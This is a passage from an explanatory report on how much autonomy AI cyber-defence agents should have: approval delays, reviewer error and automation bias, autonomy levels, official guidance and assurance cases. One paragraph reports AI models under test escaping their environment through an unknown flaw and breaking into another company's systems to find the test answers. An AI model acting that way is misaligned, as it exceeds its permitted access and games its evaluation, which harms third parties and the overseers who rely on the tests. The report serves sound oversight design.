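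Making isolation easy to undo has a larger effect than speeding up the reviewer. With a 15-minute wait, reducing the harm of a mistake from 1 to 0.1 lowers the threshold for acting from 0.25 to 0.03, so the defender could act immediately after a single alert.

The harm rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because real harm may be close to zero for days and then jump when the intruder reaches a backup server. An organisation would have to choose a rate for each type of machine, and its choice would determine how often the defender acts without human approval.

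### Reviewers who make mistakes

Antipov's October 2026 article includes the claim that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without it. The claim probably comes from Bono's trial, whose figures match. In that trial, a Microsoft researcher tested a Microsoft product on phishing emails rather than attacks in general.

Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups that judged queues of 25 emails Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without AI. A second saw the AI agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. A third had its emails sorted by the agent's verdicts but was not told about the agent.

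The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes. For ten malicious emails, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation. Each analyst's queue contained one of these emails. Of the analysts who saw the wrong verdict, 46% missed the attack, compared with 17% of those without AI. The ratio is 2.7, presumably the source of the "three times" figure. With just over 50 analysts in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.4 to 5, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

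The analysts who accepted the agent's wrong verdicts may have been acting reasonably. Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct. Analysts without AI flagged 83% of the emails used for the planted errors, but also 35% of harmless ones. If a verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, a suspicion with that error rate raises the probability of an attack only to about 11%. The trial awarded four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so an analyst who followed the agent against their own suspicion would have scored better on average. Telling analysts to be more vigilant would not change that, because they would need better evidence of their own to gain by overruling the agent.

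Bono recommends that analysts no longer be shown the emails that the agent has cleared. This saves time, but lets through every attack the agent misses, instead of about half of them. If 12% of emails are malicious, as in the collection, and the agent catches 80% of attacks, analysts reading the cleared emails would find one missed attack for roughly every two hours of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a successful phishing email costs the organisation.

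Approving an isolation is a different task because the AI has already raised the alarm. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of analysts agreed, while 48% of analysts judging the same emails without AI also called them malicious, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agent was right, 88% agreed. These rates come from phishing emails rather than servers, but they can stand in for a fallible reviewer who approves 54% of wrongful isolations and refuses 12% of justified ones. If refusing a justified isolation leads to further harm of 5, the thresholds for acting at once fall from 0.71 to 0.32 for a 2-minute wait and from 0.25 to 0.11 for a 15-minute wait. Above a belief of 0.43, asking this reviewer would do more harm than good even if the answer came instantly.

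Approval covers only the actions a defender proposes, so nobody is asked to review a wrong decision to wait. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation bias and distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, when they miss what the automation failed to flag. The same research found that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, and reduce it only when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Deciding first takes time, so it suits a later audit better than an emergency. An auditor could judge a random sample of the steps at which the defender waited, without being told that it had waited.

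A second AI would review decisions faster than a person, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five approaches to AI triage on 1,247 alerts, and all five missed the same 26 of the 225 attacks, partly because the AI often dismissed an attack when its searches returned no records. A new system, AIDA, never reached a final decision on an attack without any records, and it sent 23 of the 26 to analysts. A useful second check therefore needs different evidence from the first. Antipov similarly points out that missing logs can't show that a suspicious program contacted nobody.

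### Moving the decision off the clock

Proofs, shields and belief tables can take minutes or hours to compute, but developers can do that work before an incident. The remaining run-time work is small by comparison. Even the 19-second lookahead in the service testbed would allow harm of about 0.06 on a compromised server, compared with 3 for a 15-minute wait.

People can also approve a class of actions in advance instead of approving each case. A rule might allow the defender to isolate any user's workstation when the belief exceeds 0.2, up to five workstations at a time. A security team can debate such a rule for a week and test it on past incidents. The limit of five matters because the delay calculation treats each machine separately. Isolating one workstation may cause little disruption, but isolating fifty at once could stop a business from working, and an intruder might set off alerts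 to cause this.

For reversible steps, the review can come after the action. Suppose a wrongful isolation carries a penalty of 0.05 for every minute the server is offline, and the reviewer reconnects clean servers. Reviewing first then has an expected loss of 0.2bT from harm, and isolating first has an expected loss of 0.05(1 − b)T from downtime. The review time T cancels, so isolating first has the lower expected loss whenever b exceeds 0.2, whether the review takes two minutes or an hour. The reviewer's mistakes cancel too, as long as they are equally likely before and after the isolation. A fixed penalty, such as for cutting off everyone who is logged in, would raise the threshold, particularly for short reviews. The review still has to happen, because a wrongful isolation won't be reversed unless someone checks it.

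Irreversible steps need stronger evidence to justify acting without approval. If wiping a clean server does 20 units of harm, approval takes 15 minutes and the server is still connected, the defender should wipe at once only when the probability of compromise is above 0.87. Isolating the server first might cut the harm from waiting to 0.01 units a minute, which raises the threshold to 0.993. Isolation therefore gives a person time to approve the wipe, and the two steps need different levels of authority even when they are part of the same response.

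A request for approval also needs a time limit, because the reviewer may be unavailable. For example, suppose the belief is 0.5 and the reviewer answers correctly within 2 minutes 80% of the time, but otherwise takes an hour. The expected loss is 0.50 for isolating at once, 1.36 for waiting until the reviewer answers, and 0.30 for waiting 2 minutes and then isolating if there is no answer.

The default when approval doesn't arrive in time should depend on the action. The defender can isolate a server once time runs out, but it should wait for approval before wiping it, and can keep the server isolated in the meantime. The defender should also recheck the situation before acting on a late approval, since orders held back until an agent was free sometimes did harm in CAGE-4.

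### Levels of authority

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) gives security leaders a table for documenting such decisions, with one row for each kind of security work in which an AI's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, when a person can approve or undo the action, what harm remains possible, and which events or date reopen the decision. Zeltser cites a survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

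There are five levels of autonomy, adapted from those for self-driving cars. In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser describes them as follows:

- Manual: a person does all the work
- Advisory: the AI recommends and a person acts
- Supervised: the AI acts after a person approves
- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions
- Independent: the AI acts and a person audits afterwards

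Zeltser regards the step from Supervised to Conditional as the largest, because it first lets the AI act without approval for each action. The level of autonomy depends on how far the damage from a mistake could spread and how quickly someone could reverse it. For example, an agent that moves phishing emails to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them can handle routine removals without approval.

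Zeltser's examples concern language-model agents, but the levels also fit a learned network defender. The table below is one possible set of choices.

| Response | If it is a mistake | Level | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a decoy or collect more data | Little is lost | Independent | No answer needed |
| Isolate a workstation | One user is offline until a review | Conditional | It stays isolated and the case goes to a senior analyst |
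| Isolate a shared login server | Many users are offline | Supervised, with a 2-minute limit | Isolate if the belief is still above the threshold |
| Wipe and rebuild a server | Data and evidence may be lost | Supervised | Keep it isolated but don't wipe it |

The matrix records a judgement but doesn't supply the evidence for it. Zeltser wants agents to earn autonomy through a track record, but a short one is weak evidence. If people have approved 100 isolations and found no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is still about 3%. Most of those cases would also come from ordinary days, when no skilled intruder was trying to mislead the defender.

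Official guidance is similar but less detailed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), which NCSC New Zealand lists as joint work with agencies including Canada's and the UK's, would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. It also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a workstation is reversible but changes the state of the network, so an organisation has to decide which rule applies. The guidance includes system restoration among the destructive or irreversible changes that need approval, so KEEP would need dozens of approvals in every CAGE-4 episode.

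The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, mainly covers agents built on language models. It recommends using such agents only for low-risk tasks and increasing their independence gradually. Its examples of actions that need approval, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, include resetting systems and deleting critical records. It also recommends that agents stop and refer the matter to a person whenever the situation is uncertain.

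Stopping when uncertain is a sensible default for an agent that pays invoices, where stopping is usually harmless. It suits network defence less well, because a defender under partial observability is nearly always uncertain, and stopping leaves a possible intruder connected. A safer default would be to contain any intruder with a reversible step and then request a review.

DIGIT describes the broader categories that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses. A person "in the loop" approves actions beforehand, a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a system with people "out of the loop" runs without review. During a fast attack, a person on the loop helps only if they can notice and intervene in time, and someone who checks a dashboard every ten minutes is in practice reviewing the system's actions afterwards.

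### The arguments over wider autonomy

Supporters of wider autonomy expect the gap between attackers and human defenders to grow. Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) predicts a tipping point at which there are too few people to respond in time. Frazer-Nash builds autonomous cyber defences, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the NCSC has a similar worry. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC's Cyber Shield plan envisages AI agents that attack and defend networks in real time, as well as automatic repair of software flaws. The NCSC acknowledges that several parts of the plan need more research.

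The evidence on reviewers strengthens this argument. Approval has drawbacks as a safeguard, because harm can occur during the wait and reviewers can make errors.

Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures, which faster response doesn't address. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio, responding in SecurityWeek to the NCSC's plan, argues that old infrastructure and slow patching will prevent defence at true machine speed.

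Antipov adds that many companies don't know what each of their servers does or who may switch it off. Those companies can't estimate how much harm wrongly isolating a server would do, and the delay calculation depends on that estimate. Antipov would let AI investigate within preset powers but put tighter limits on its power to block systems.

*The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a SANS survey of 536 professionals, 63% of whom reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Common complaints were false positives, trouble with new threats, and confident answers that were wrong. The survey concerned AI tools in general. There is even less evidence from the use of learned network defenders, since researchers know of none in production.

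In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models with some safeguards off when the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment. They then entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to find the test's answers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took the incident both as a sign of how capable automated attacks may become and as a reason to limit agents' permissions and extend their autonomy only as assurance improves.

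The case for wider autonomy seems strongest for reversible containment of single machines, where minutes matter and a mistake does little harm. It is weak for wiping machines, acting on shared services and responding to slow espionage. This is compatible with CSET's 2023 observation that some defensive work doesn't need autonomous agents because speed isn't the limiting factor.

### What an assurance case would contain

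An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each claim and the conditions under which it holds. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint CSET report published by the Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, lists six requirements that such a case could be built around. The defender must adapt to new threats, keep logs that an auditor can follow, obey an operator who redirects or stops it, show people what is happening, resist theft and tampering, and work on networks that differ from its training environment. The report also calls for capability and trustworthiness thresholds that match the risk of the decisions a defender is allowed to make.

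The UK's ARCD programme has tried out a process for collecting the evidence. Frazer-Nash leads the track that builds the agents, and a separate contractor, QinetiQ, evaluates them. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes a six-phase process with repeated cycles of testing, in which evaluators identify the main risks and update them as evidence comes in.

In the demonstration, agents trained and competed in a simulator called PrimAITE, and the best one moved to a more realistic environment, PalisAIDE. Both represented a military communication network with two types of attacker and a range of users. QinetiQ scored the agent by whether users could complete four mission objectives, not by its training reward. The evaluators first measured the network with neither attack nor defence, then the effect of attacks, then how well the agent restored the network. They also measured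 how much the agent disrupted the mission when there was no attack, which is important because a deployed agent spends most of its time not under attack.

QinetiQ found gaps between the simulator and the more realistic environment, and thinks more varied training would help. Its account gives no scores. QinetiQ also says that acceptance frameworks, the standards for deciding whether the evidence is good enough, still need work.

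For a network defender, the case would need at least the following:

- the network, attackers and actions it covers
- results against attackers trained to exploit the defender, in a measure other than its reward
- the disruption it causes when there is no attack
- the actions it cannot take alone, and the mechanism that prevents them
- measured times for stopping it and for undoing each kind of action
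- the error rates of its reviewers, measured with planted mistakes as in Bono's trial
- logs that connect each action to the alerts, the belief and the rule that authorised it

Much of this evidence has a limited life. What lapses depends on whether the evidence concerns the trained policy, the network or both.

| Evidence | After the defender is retrained | After the network changes |
|---|---|---|
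| Surrogate trees and ordering tests | Lapses | Holds for the old situations only |
| Proof about the policy's response to a range of inputs | Lapses | Holds if the inputs keep their meaning and range |
| Simulated scores and model checking of the whole loop | Lapses | Lapses |
| Shield that forbids certain actions | Holds | Lapses if the change allows a transition missing from its model |
| Alert rates used to compute the belief | Holds | Lapses until someone measures them again |
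| Record of familiar transitions | Lapses, because new actions produce new transitions | Lapses |
| Measured time to undo an isolation | Holds | Lapses |
| Reviewers' error rates | Lapses, because the advice has changed | Needs a new check |

Retraining needs this caution even when the code stays the same, since KEEP's scores varied when it was retrained. Zeltser likewise treats a significant change of model as a reason to revisit the decision on autonomy. If a defender kept learning during operation, every update would invalidate the existing evidence about it, so an operator would do better to freeze the policy between reviews.

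Network changes are harder to spot because routine maintenance can cause them without anyone telling the security team. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends continued monitoring for drift, and a numerical threshold can trigger reevaluation. In the one-server example, a rule could suspend the defender's authority to act alone when a server known to be clean raises more than 20 alerts in 100 steps, twice the usual number. The rule would trigger by chance in about one in a thousand 100-step periods, and it would detect a tripled false-alarm rate 98% of the time.
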